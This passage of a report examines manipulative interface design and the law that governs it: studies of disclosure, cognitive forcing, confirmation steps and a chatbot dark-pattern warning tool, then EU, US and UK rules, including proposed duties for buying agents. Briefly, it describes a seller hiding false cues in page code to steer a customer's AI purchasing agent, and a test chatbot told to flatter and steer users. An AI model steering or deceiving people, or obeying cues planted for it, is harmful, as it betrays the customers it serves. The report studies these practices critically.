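This counts as manipulating the agent if manipulation can include interfering with any process that makes choices. But most accounts of manipulation concern a person's judgement, and it is disputed whether software has judgement in the relevant sense. The case against the insurer does not depend on the answer, because interfering with a customer's tool can cheat the customer, as when a trader tampers with their kitchen scales.

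Whether the customer has also been manipulated depends on what the agent does next. If it reports that experts recommend Plan 1 and asks for approval, the insurer has manipulated the customer through the agent, because the false claim reaches the customer, who may rely on it when deciding. If the agent buys the plan without asking, the customer never considers the two plans, so the insurer has not distorted the customer's reasoning about them. "Fraud" or "sabotage" may describe this case better than "manipulation". The view based on interests and power applies easily to both cases, because the insurer has used its control of the page to gain at the customer's expense.

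Shulman argues that regulators should extend consumer protection to "algorithmic consumers", since existing US guidance is aimed at practices that deceive people. The phrase is useful if it means protecting people who shop through agents, but misleading if it suggests that the agent pays. Proposed European rules on purchasing agents also concern the protection of people who shop this way.

Some cues meant for agents also help customers. An insurer might add "covers burst pipes" in plain text so that agents can find it. This could be a mecha-nudge by Frey and Ethayarajh's definition, but it helps a customer with old plumbing. One way to tell such cues from manipulative ones is to ask whether the customer would accept the cue as a reason for the purchase. Cover for burst pipes is a good reason if the policy includes it, while a pre-ticked box or a bigger button is a poor one.

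Developers can test which cues changed a choice more easily with agents than with people. They can run the same agent on the same page thousands of times, with and without a badge, and it will not remember earlier visits unless they let it. If adding the badge switches the agent's purchase from Plan 2 to Plan 1, the customer can reasonably expect the badge to be true and relevant to their needs.

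## Whether disclosure, delay and balanced design protect people

An insurer can test its cues carefully and still keep the ones that mislead customers, so researchers and campaigners have looked for safeguards. Some tell customers about a cue, warn them when it appears or slow them down. Others change the screen so customers have less to resist.

### Telling people about a nudge

A disclosure on an insurance page might read, "We have highlighted Plan 1 because we would like you to buy it." In theory, customers who know why the plan is highlighted can take that into account when they choose. The philosopher Luc Bovens expected openness to weaken nudges, and wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark".

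Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this idea on 758 people who filled in an imaginary advance directive, a form that sets out which treatments a person would want if they became too ill to say. The form had answers already ticked for five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube. The ticked answers favoured comfort for some people and a longer life for others. Half of the participants learned about the ticked answers before they started and half only afterwards.

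Without a warning, people chose comfort 46.9 percent of the time when it was the default and 30.2 percent of the time when longer life was the default, a gap of 17 percentage points. With a warning, the gap shrank to 10 points. People who learned about the defaults afterwards then filled in a new form with no options preselected, and a gap of 11 points remained. The defaults had no effect on a more general question about the goal of care, where over three-quarters of people wanted comfort regardless of the default.

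*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 23 publications covering almost 16,000 participants. On average, nudges changed behaviour slightly more when people knew about them, by 0.12 standard deviations. That increase may not be real, because it disappeared under some corrections for publication bias and when the researchers used only studies that included a group with no nudge. But they found no sign that disclosure generally weakens nudges.

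This suggests that a hospital can nudge its doctors openly and still influence them, but also that disclosure may not protect customers. If manipulation has to be hidden, as Susser and colleagues argue, disclosing a highlight could stop it from counting as manipulative without changing what people buy.

The evidence provides little information about colour or motion, because 88 percent of the results that Bruns and colleagues combined came from studies of defaults. A default saves effort even when people know why it is there. A flashing button instead attracts attention, so people might not read a disclosure in small type beside it.

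People who recognise steering may still go along with it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four participants noticed they were being steered towards sponsored products. "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the steering's effect. In another experiment the paper cites, people recognised that an assistant was steering them and still often chose the product it promoted.

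Choosing a promoted product can be reasonable, since the product may be good. A customer who learns that an insurer prefers Plan 1 still has to find out whether Plan 2 is better, and the disclosure doesn't help with that.

### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a screen so that people have to think or answer before they can see or accept advice. An insurance assistant might ask customers to choose a plan before it shows its recommendation, so that they have their own choice to compare with it.

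Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of holding back an AI's suggestion. The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click to request the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it.

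The table shows what happened when the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

| When people saw the AI's suggestion | Followed the wrong advice | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 64% | 8% |
| After cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| Never | Not applicable | 49% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong. The three versions did not differ significantly from one another. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people chose the best replacement about equally often with forcing (33 percent) and without it (35 percent).

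Forcing also has drawbacks. Someone who waited 30 seconds on each of the 13 questions in a block would have waited six and a half minutes in total. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that picks its layout by customer ratings would probably drop the forcing.

The benefits may also be uneven. Among people who said they enjoyed thinking hard, forcing designs reduced the share who followed wrong advice from 77 to 57 percent. Among the rest, the share fell from 50 to 37 percent, a drop that could have been due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues warn that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups.

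Later work suggests that which question people have to answer matters more than how many they answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to their mental load. Asking them what would happen if a step changed was less effective, though they thought it was more helpful. Using both prompts had no clear benefit.

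Delay has a similar limit. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites research on pauses in conversations with AI, in which people skimmed when there was too little friction and felt burdened when there was too much. A delay that ends once the user has engaged with the task might work better, and *Who Thinks First?* (2026) compares this approach with a fixed wait. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, reports that several interventions had no effect or a negative effect on whether people relied on AI when they should.

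### Asking customers to confirm

A simpler way to make people reflect is to ask, "Are you sure?" Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues tested this prompt on 7,430 people in six European countries in *Testing for Manipulation*, using a measure that comes close to detecting manipulation itself.

Participants first stated the monthly discount they would require on an entertainment package to let the provider share their data. They then chose between a package that kept their data private and a cheaper one that shared it. The researchers set the discount €2.50 below what each person had asked for, so anyone who took the cheaper package contradicted their stated preference. Participants earned ten times as much for a consistent choice as for an inconsistent one.

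Some people saw a plain page, and others saw one of three dark patterns promoting the cheaper package. One hid the data sharing behind three dots that people had to click. Another used an emotional message that began "Don't waste time looking for what to watch." The third added a picture to that message, chosen to suit an extrovert or an introvert. The researchers also paid half of the participants to explain their choice, while the other half lost money for every second they took.

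On the plain page, 38 percent of people who had to explain themselves chose inconsistently, compared with 45 percent of those in a hurry. The table shows how many percentage points each dark pattern added and how many a confirmation step then removed.

| Dark pattern | Added when people explained | Removed by confirming | Added when people hurried | Removed by confirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden data sharing | 12.3 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
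| Emotional message | 6.0 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Message and matched picture | 9.8 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 0.7 |

All the increases were statistically significant except the emotional message's effect on hurried people, but none of the reductions were significant. For the matched picture, the researchers also tested a confirmation step that told people the provider had used their data to tailor the offer, and this made no significant difference either.

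Extra time didn't prevent inconsistent choices when the page hid the data sharing. People who explained their choices took 144 seconds on average, six times as long as those in a hurry, but about half of each group still chose inconsistently.

Bogliacino and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that dark patterns work mainly by exploiting fast thinking. If they did, hurried people should have been more susceptible and the confirmation step should have helped. That conclusion may be too strong, because hurried people were already inconsistent 45 percent of the time on the plain page. This is close to the rate expected from random choice, so a dark pattern had less room to increase inconsistency.

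The confirmation step was also a weak reminder. It showed people the package they had just picked and asked them to confirm or change it, without mentioning what they had said earlier. A better prompt might read, "You wanted €4 off to share your data, and this plan takes off €1.50." An insurer could remind a customer that they had asked for water damage cover and were about to buy a plan without it.

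### Warnings during a conversation

A separate program could watch for manipulation and warn the user. In August 2026, Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested such a tool, an animated dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when it detects a dark pattern. The dog uses a separate AI model, so the chatbot doesn't have to check its own output.

The researchers split 150 Americans into five groups of 30. Everyone used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and to research a presentation about social media. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to use ten dark patterns, such as flattering the user or favouring one hotel. After each one, the participant made a decision, and could follow the chatbot's steer or not. Participants could also flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern.

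| Group | Followed the chatbot's steer | Flagged the dark patterns |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot, compared with no protection. Half of the unprotected group chose a hotel that cost more and had a lower rating than the alternative, while 13 percent of the group with the dismissible warning did.

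The researchers had expected the compulsory reply to work best because it forced people to think. Writing the reply may have used up attention that people needed for the decision, but the study did not measure attention. The difference between the two kinds of warning was not significant, and with 30 people per group, the experiment can't establish that requiring a reply makes a warning less effective.

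Across all the groups, 80 percent of people flagged none of the dark patterns. The dismissible warning changed people's decisions without making them noticeably better at flagging manipulation. They resisted the dark patterns without clearly recognising them, the reverse of what happened in the shopping experiments.

The warnings may also have made people more cautious in general. For eight of the ten dark patterns, resisting meant declining the chatbot's suggestion. The compliance figures cover only decisions where the chatbot was steering people, so they don't measure whether the warnings also discouraged people from taking good advice. This matters because the detector mistakenly flagged some messages that the researchers had not designed to be manipulative. In the group with dismissible warnings, each person received an average of four such alerts, alongside roughly nine on messages that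 were designed to manipulate.

The choices had no real consequences, and people used the dog for less than an hour. Someone who saw it every day might start to ignore it. The tool itself also steers people, so Poonsiriwong and colleagues want independent audits of such monitors. They also want the monitors to run on the user's own device, because a company that could read every conversation might learn which users are easiest to influence.

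### Equal prominence and equal effort

Balanced design is meant to remove the pressure rather than help people withstand it. Equal prominence means the options to accept and refuse are equally easy to notice. Equal effort means refusing takes no more steps, time or trouble than accepting.

Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat (2026) wrote *Breaking the extractive digital business model* on behalf of EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. They want the law to treat an interface as deceptive if it makes refusing, withdrawing or leaving harder than accepting, even when the extra effort is spread over several screens. California already has a rule on symmetrical choices. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat also want companies to keep records of their design decisions and run fairness tests.

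A design team could check screen B, with its bright button for Plan 1 and grey one for Plan 2, in four ways:

- **Size.** Suppose the Plan 1 button measures 240 by 60 pixels and the Plan 2 button 120 by 40. The first has three times the area.
- **Contrast.** Web accessibility guidelines calculate contrast as (L₁ + 0.05) ÷ (L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. On a white page, a dark blue button with a luminance of 0.05 has a contrast of 10.5. A pale grey one with a luminance of 0.65 has a contrast of only 1.5.
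- **Clicks.** The team counts every step needed to accept and to refuse, including any prompts that return later. Screen B passes, because one click buys either plan. Screen D fails, since the offer keeps coming back.
- **Later regret.** The team randomly shows customers either the old screen or a balanced one. A month later, it asks buyers whether they would switch plans if switching were free. If 12 percent say yes after the old screen and 5 percent after the balanced one, the old layout is probably causing mistakes.

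The first three checks take minutes but can miss how people interpret a design. Two buttons might have the same size and contrast while one looks inactive, so the team should also ask a few users which buttons they think work. Regret is closer to what matters, but it takes longer to measure and the results depend on the question asked. The coffee and hotel experiment by Halimeh and colleagues showed that general satisfaction scores are too blunt. A quicker alternative, adapted from Bogliacino and colleagues, is to ask customers what they need before they see the plans, then count how many choose a plan that conflicts with their answers.

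Making the buttons match may not change many choices by itself. In a second experiment, Bogliacino and colleagues asked 120 people to choose between lotteries, and sometimes put a blue button on the option that contradicted their earlier preferences. The button alone raised inconsistent choices by 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance. Adding the words "I want to choose this" raised them by 5.7 points. But people became more consistent with practice on plain screens and not on highlighted ones. In the second half of the task, the highlight raised inconsistent choices by 8.6 points. A balanced layout might therefore matter most on pages that customers use often.

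### When one option should stand out

Giving options equal prominence can make the better one harder to notice. If the hospital's prescribing screen showed "Correct the dose" and "Order anyway" in the same size and colour, the design would be balanced but less safe than the red warning. Making both options equally easy to choose can also cause harm, because an extra step before the dangerous order might save a patient. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research on security warnings that briefly blocked a risky action until people had attended to the important information. These warnings made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

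Hospitals' need for red warnings is a good reason not to require every pair of options to look alike, but it doesn't justify an insurer hiding its cancel button. It is therefore a weaker objection to the proposal from Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, which concerns choices that protect people's rights, such as refusing consent or cancelling a subscription.

A hospital can safely assume, without asking, that doctors want to avoid overdoses. For other choices, the interface could highlight the option that best fits the user's stated aims. If a customer says they want the lowest premium, the assistant should highlight the cheaper plan, even if the insurer earns less from it. Refusing the highlighted plan should still take one click.

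This rule is harder to check than one requiring equal size, because a reviewer has to compare what many customers said with what the assistant then highlighted. It also doesn't cover exclusions that customers have never heard of. For those, an insurer could put an exclusion for burst pipes, for example, at the top for everyone whose pipes it would affect, whichever plan they are considering.

### Who has to do the work

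Disclosure leaves most of the burden on users, who have to read the notice, work out how the cue might affect them and decide how to respond. Cognitive forcing and confirmation steps also take time from people who would have chosen well anyway. If an insurer made a million customers wait 30 seconds each, the delays would total more than 8,000 hours. A warning tool detects the cue for users, but they still have to install the tool, judge its alerts and resist the cue.

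Balanced design shifts much of this work to the company, which can fix a misleading grey button once for everybody. Defaults can do the same. Bogliacino and colleagues cite a test in which Chile's consumer protection authority tried several cookie notices on its own website and found that one whose default favoured the consumer was the most effective. Customers still have to compare the plans, and they depend on the company to change its screen or on a regulator to require the change. A browser warning is more useful when neither will act, because customers can install it without the insurer's permission.

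## How European law draws the line

European Union law has no single test for manipulative interfaces. Separate laws cover sellers, online platforms and AI systems, so the same countdown timer can be illegal under one law and outside the scope of another. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to the widest range of interfaces. Under this directive, a court decides whether a business misled consumers or put them under improper pressure, and doesn't have to decide whether a cue is manipulative.

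### Misleading cues

The directive covers businesses that sell to consumers in the EU, including those based elsewhere, as the Commission notes in its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act. A practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though the facts are correct. To count as misleading, it must also be likely to lead that consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that entering a shop can be such a decision, so clicking through to an offer probably counts too.

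The directive's blacklist names practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so regulators don't have to prove that a listed practice had any effect on consumers. One item is falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to get an immediate decision. The false clock on screen C fits this description. An insurer could cite Hmurovic's results on countdowns in its defence under the ordinary test, but they would be irrelevant under the blacklist.

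The blacklist item refers to time, not stock. A false "only 2 left" falls more clearly under the ordinary rule on misleading actions, which lists a product's availability among the facts a trader must not misrepresent. The same rule could apply to the grey button on screen B, because it makes Plan 2 look unavailable.

A bright or flashing button that makes no false claim is harder to challenge. A regulator would have to rely on the directive's general clause and show that the practice falls short of professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that people can reasonably expect from an honest trader. The practice must also be likely to "materially distort" consumers' behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so changing what they decide. In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the Commission wrote that traders should take steps to keep their interfaces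 from distorting consumers' decisions, and that a dark pattern can be unfair even if nobody intended it. The second point helps regulators challenge layouts that software picks by automated testing. But if both plans' terms are easy to read, a regulator would find it difficult to show that a bright colour appreciably impairs customers' ability to make an informed decision. Flashing might do so if it keeps customers from reading about Plan 2 at all.

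The directive may protect people who click the brightest button, even though its average consumer is supposed to be observant. In a 2024 case about Compass Banca, an Italian lender that offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance, the Court of Justice accepted that biases in thinking can impair the average consumer's decisions. But it held that presenting the loan and the insurance together was not automatically unfair. Italy's competition authority had wanted a seven-day gap between the two signatures. The Court allowed national authorities to require a reasonable gap once they have found a practice unfair, unless a less restrictive remedy would work equally well.

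### When pressure becomes aggressive

A practice is aggressive under the directive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence in a way that is likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice and change their decision. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over a consumer, with or without the use or threat of force, to apply pressure that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision.

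Undue influence is therefore broader than coercion as most philosophers define it, but it doesn't cover all manipulation, because a cue that nobody notices may apply no pressure.

A bright button applies hardly any pressure, and although a countdown applies some, an ordinary online shop has little power over a customer who can close the page. An insurer has much more power over a customer whose claim it controls, so a ten-minute countdown on an offer to settle that claim could be undue influence even if the deadline were real.

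The Court of Justice considered similar pressure in a 2019 case about the telecoms company Orange Polska. A courier brought customers their contracts and waited while they signed. The Court held that this arrangement was not aggressive in itself, even if customers had not read the terms beforehand. It could become aggressive if, for example, the courier told them that any delay would mean worse terms later, or that the courier would get a bad evaluation from their employer if the customer didn't sign. The first example is close to a spoken countdown and the second to a guilt trip. The Court did not limit the first example to false warnings, so accuracy may not be a complete defence for a seller who uses a deadline to rush people. But a court might find the same message less oppressive on a screen, because no courier is there waiting.

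The directive also lists factors for courts to consider, including the timing and persistence of the pressure and any disproportionate barrier to using rights under a contract. Both factors weigh against Screen D, which keeps repeating the offer and locks the claims form. The blacklist also covers persistent, unwanted solicitations by remote media. Another item covers insurers who discourage claims by demanding irrelevant documents or systematically ignoring letters, and locking the claims form has much the same effect.

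Another factor is whether the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A flooded kitchen probably qualifies, but a tendency to panic at countdown timers probably does not, even if an insurer's software detects that tendency and shows timers only to customers who have it. Helberger and colleagues' concept of digital vulnerability is meant to cover that kind of targeting.

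### Platforms and financial services

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is worded more broadly. It forbids online platforms to deceive or manipulate people through the way they design or run an interface. The ban also covers interfaces that materially distort or impair users' free and informed choices by other means. The article allows the Commission to issue guidelines on particular designs, such as giving some choices more prominence, asking users again after they have chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

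Article 25 applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which store information that users provide and make it public. An insurer's website that sells only its own plans isn't a platform, and the smallest companies are exempt. The article also doesn't apply to practices "covered by" the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. A highlighted "Buy" button is a commercial practice and a cookie notice involves personal data, so the article excludes many of the best-known dark patterns.

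"Covered by" could mean that the other law regulates the practice or that it prohibits it. If it means "regulates", Article 25 would not apply to a marketplace's bright button, even if consumer law permitted the button. If it means "prohibits", Article 25 could still apply to designs that consumer law allows. The first reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but under it Article 25 would apply to far fewer practices.

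The Commission has applied the article mostly to designs that are not about buying. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including the deceptive design of its blue checkmark. Anyone could pay for the mark, and X did not meaningfully check who was behind the account, so users could easily take it as proof of identity. The case shows that a small visual cue can break the law if it misleads people. Two months before the fine, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram used dark patterns in their systems for reporting illegal content.

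Since June 2026, a separate rule has required EU countries to stop companies that sell insurance and other financial services online from using deceptive or manipulative interfaces. The wording is almost the same as in Article 25, but this rule covers a company's own website. Each country must take measures against at least one of three designs: making some choices more prominent, repeating requests, and making it difficult to cancel. One country could therefore restrict the highlighted Plan 1 button in the insurance example while another focuses on cancellation.

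### The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only to practices that meet all four of its elements.

**Technique.** The system must use subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices give the example of images or text shown during a video too briefly for viewers to notice consciously, but which can still influence them. An ordinary flashing button is different because customers can see it. But the guidelines also mention misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people don't notice another. A flashing button that keeps customers from noticing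 Plan 2 in this way might qualify.

"Purposefully" may not require a human manipulator because, according to the guidelines, an AI system can learn manipulative techniques from its training without anyone planning it. An insurer might therefore not escape the ban by explaining that its software had started using the flashing button as a result of testing.

The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting how people behave. Either is enough, so a regulator without evidence of the company's intent can rely on the technique's effect.

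**Impaired decision.** The distortion must come from appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and must cause them to decide differently. The wording comes largely from consumer law, and this is hard to prove under both laws for the same reasons. A sales test in which a flashing button raises purchases shows that some people decided differently, not that they were less able to understand the choice.

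The decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, **significant harm**. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and may affect the person who makes the decision, someone else or a group. The guidelines mention the harm's severity, scale and duration, whether it is reversible, and how vulnerable the affected people are.

The table applies these elements to three cues on the assumption that an AI system selected each one.

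| Element | Image too brief to notice | Visible flashing button | False countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Yes, subliminal | Possibly, as misdirection | Yes, deceptive |
| Distortion of behaviour | Depends on its aim or effect | Possible when the choice is close | Yes, if its aim is to rush people |
| Impaired decision | Needs evidence that it changed choices | Unlikely beside a clear comparison | Possible if people skip the comparison |
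| Significant harm | Depends on what people do | Rare | Rare |

The requirement of significant harm alone excludes most sales buttons. A customer who pays €60 a year too much for insurance has lost money, but few people would call the harm significant. If a false countdown clock led 100,000 customers to overpay by that amount, they would lose €6 million a year in total. The ban can cover harm to a group, but regulators would have to decide whether many small losses add up to significant harm. A clearer case would be an assistant that deceives people with serious debts into taking loans they can't repay.

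The ban also does not cover a page designed entirely by a person and running no AI system. Its application to shop pages written by AI, like those Krauß and colleagues studied, is less certain, because the AI may play no part once the page is online. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The law firm Goodwin (2025) concluded that the Act imposes minimal obligations on chatbots and customer service assistants unless they use explicitly manipulative practices.

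The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the ban means. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the proposal left this ban unchanged.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would close much of the gap between consumer law and the rule for platforms, but the European Parliament and the EU's member states must first agree on a text. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every EU country rather than through separate national laws. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that companies would have 12 months to comply after the act entered into force, and calls this short for a law that would require so many interfaces to change.

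Article 10 would ban any trader from running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act has similar wording, but Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including an insurer that sells only its own plans. Article 10 would also absorb the separate rule on financial services, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

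The word "likely" means regulators would not have to find customers the design had actually deceived. But much would depend on how courts understood "manipulate", since a flashing button might count as manipulation under Noggle's account but not under Susser and colleagues'. The word "otherwise" may also matter, because it suggests that manipulation is one way of distorting behaviour. If so, a cue unlikely to change anyone's decision might be legal even if its designer hoped it would mislead people.

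An annex would ban particular designs in all circumstances. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts 62 blacklisted practices in total, ten of them dark patterns. The ten include:

- false claims that a product has almost sold out, an example from the Commission that appears in The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026)
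- making it seem that the consumer has no option except the highlighted one, and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, as Dolejš describes them
- pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups, according to The Next Web's *Digital Fairness Act: EU moves to outlaw dark patterns and subscription traps* (2026)
- fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing, which Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, mentions.

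The item on highlighting fits screen B closely. The bright button for Plan 1 and the inactive-looking one for Plan 2 make Plan 1 look like the only choice. If the insurer made Plan 2's button look usable, it could keep the bright colour without breaking this rule, though the general ban in Article 10 might still apply. The list would therefore ban creating a false impression of the options, but not visual emphasis itself.

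The ban on false scarcity would give regulators a clearer rule for a fake "only 2 left", which they now judge mainly by its likely effect on consumers. EDRi (2026) had asked for fake scarcity to be blacklisted. The Commission's 2025 consultation also covered true claims. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* lists among the practices under evaluation urgency and scarcity claims, such as countdown timers, used to pressure consumers even when the time or stock really is limited. A ban on false claims would not cover a real deadline shown in flashing red. In that case, a regulator would have to show that the display was likely to manipulate people or was an aggressive practice.

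The Commission could add to or change the list of dark patterns through a delegated act, which it adopts itself but Parliament or the member states can block. At present, only a new law can change the blacklist. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's power to change the list is likely to be disputed, because the EU's treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature.

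The Commission also wants to enforce the rules itself in some large cross-border cases, where it could fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For national fines in cross-border cases, the maximum would remain at least 4 percent of annual turnover in the countries concerned. Suppose a company has an annual turnover of €10 billion worldwide, including €1 billion in the countries where it used an illegal design. The Commission could fine it up to €600 million, while a national maximum of 4 percent would be €40 million.

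### Rules for agents that buy things

Articles 26 and 27 concern software that can conclude contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 26 would apply to companies that offer these agents to consumers, whether the agent belongs to one shop or buys from many. When people first use an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, confirm only some, such as those above a certain price, or let the agent buy without asking. They could change this setting at any time. Dolejš adds that when an agent asks for approval, it would first have to show basic information such as the price and the seller's identity.

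Whatever the setting, if the agent's provider is paid for suggesting a contract or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm the purchase. Suppose someone tells an agent to buy any suitable laptop for under €800. An agent that earns nothing from the shops could buy one immediately, but one that earns a commission from a shop would have to disclose the commission and ask for confirmation before buying there. Legal 500 compares this to a duty of loyalty and notes that agents funded by subscriptions would have more freedom to act alone.

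Christoph Busch, a law professor and co-author of *Harmful Online Choice Architecture*, sees the duty to inform as a way to keep AI agents from becoming "double agents", according to Dolejš. The duty would give companies a reason to avoid commissions, because each one would add a step for their customers. It is less certain to improve customers' decisions, because the confirmation step achieved little in Bogliacino and colleagues' experiment.

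Article 26 excludes financial services, so it would not apply to an agent that buys home insurance. A separate EU law partly fills this gap because it already requires insurers and brokers to act in their customers' best interests.

The rules also apply to the company behind the agent, but the shops it buys from could use their own cues. If a shop hides a false expert recommendation in its page's code for agents to read, a court would have to decide whether deceiving the agent also deceives the consumer under Article 10. Legal 500 reports that people would keep their consumer rights when using an agent, even when it acts without their approval. This favours protecting the consumer but doesn't settle whether the hidden recommendation is deceptive. Article 27 would relax some information duties when software acts for both buyer and seller.

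### Criticism of the proposal

Sibony and colleagues welcome the Commission's power to update the blacklist but consider it too narrow, because it covers only the digital practices. If sellers moved a newly banned online trick to phone calls, the Commission could not add the phone version without new legislation. They want the Commission to be able to update the whole list, which would keep the rules consistent but make it more pressing to settle how much the Commission may decide alone. They also call the Act's title a misnomer, since the Act would govern unfair practices in physical shops as well as online.

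Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises EDRi, is pleased with the blacklist but thinks other parts of the proposal leave too much work to users. The main example is Article 17, which would largely require companies to provide an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal expects the settings to be confusing, like those in cookie notices, and points out that 58 percent of consultation respondents who supported EU action wanted people to opt in. This figure is weak evidence of public opinion, since it covers only people who chose to respond and already favoured action. But earlier experiments on defaults suggest that many users would never use the switch.

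Companies might also use the off switch as a defence. Article 10 could already ban an addictive feature that manipulates people. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the law to specify that offering a way to turn the feature off doesn't make it legal, and to set a clearer boundary with the Digital Services Act, whose rules and enforcers would overlap with the new ones.

In its treatment of vulnerable consumers, the proposal would replace "mental or physical infirmity" with "disability" and add misfortunes or circumstances serious enough to impair a person's judgement. Critics and supporters interpret these changes differently. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how people respond to commercial pressure. Tiredness alone might not be serious enough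 to qualify, even if an insurer's software detected and used it.

Businesses object mainly to overlapping laws. Before the Commission published its proposal, the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE argued in *Digital fairness* (2025) that a new act would only duplicate existing rules, and that Europe needed enforcement instead. In *EU threatens significant fines for unfair online trade practices*, Foo and Biesemans (2026) report that some businesses criticised the published draft for the same reason. Michael McGrath, the EU's justice commissioner, replied that "we are making it harder to do business unfairly".

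The Black Friday checks give DIGITALEUROPE's argument some support. False countdowns had been on the blacklist for twenty years, yet authorities were still finding misleading pressure cues in 2025. Banning them again would achieve little by itself. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but argues that it has kept spreading under rules that make regulators prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. The proposal answers part of the industry's complaint by strengthening enforcement, because the Commission can itself enforce only consumer rules that apply directly, as a regulation does. The duplication objection is stronger for false countdowns than for highlighted buttons, because the blacklist has no specific rule against making the highlighted option look like the only one.

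## How United States and United Kingdom law draws the line

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general law against manipulative interfaces. Regulators in both countries rely mainly on older rules about misleading and unfair selling. These rules easily cover a false countdown, but they seldom cover a bright button. California has gone further for choices about personal data, where a company can break the rules just by making "yes" more eye-catching than "no".

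### Deception and unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a design is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

The false clock on screen C meets this test, because a deadline matters to someone deciding whether to buy now. The grey button on screen B might meet it too, since customers could reasonably think Plan 2 is unavailable. But a large orange button marked "Choose Plan 1" contains no false information about either plan, so it would rarely be deceptive by itself.

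To prove that a practice is unfair, even without a misleading claim, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Small losses can count as substantial if enough people suffer them. If 100,000 customers each overpaid by $60, a regulator would therefore have less trouble showing harm under this test than under the EU's AI Act, where it is unclear whether such losses add up to significant harm.

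Showing that customers couldn't reasonably avoid the loss is harder. If both plans are clearly described and customers can buy either with one click, a company can argue that the loss was avoidable. The eye-tracking experiments suggest that some people would still choose the brighter option when they like both about equally, but that is far from enough to show that they couldn't reasonably avoid the loss.

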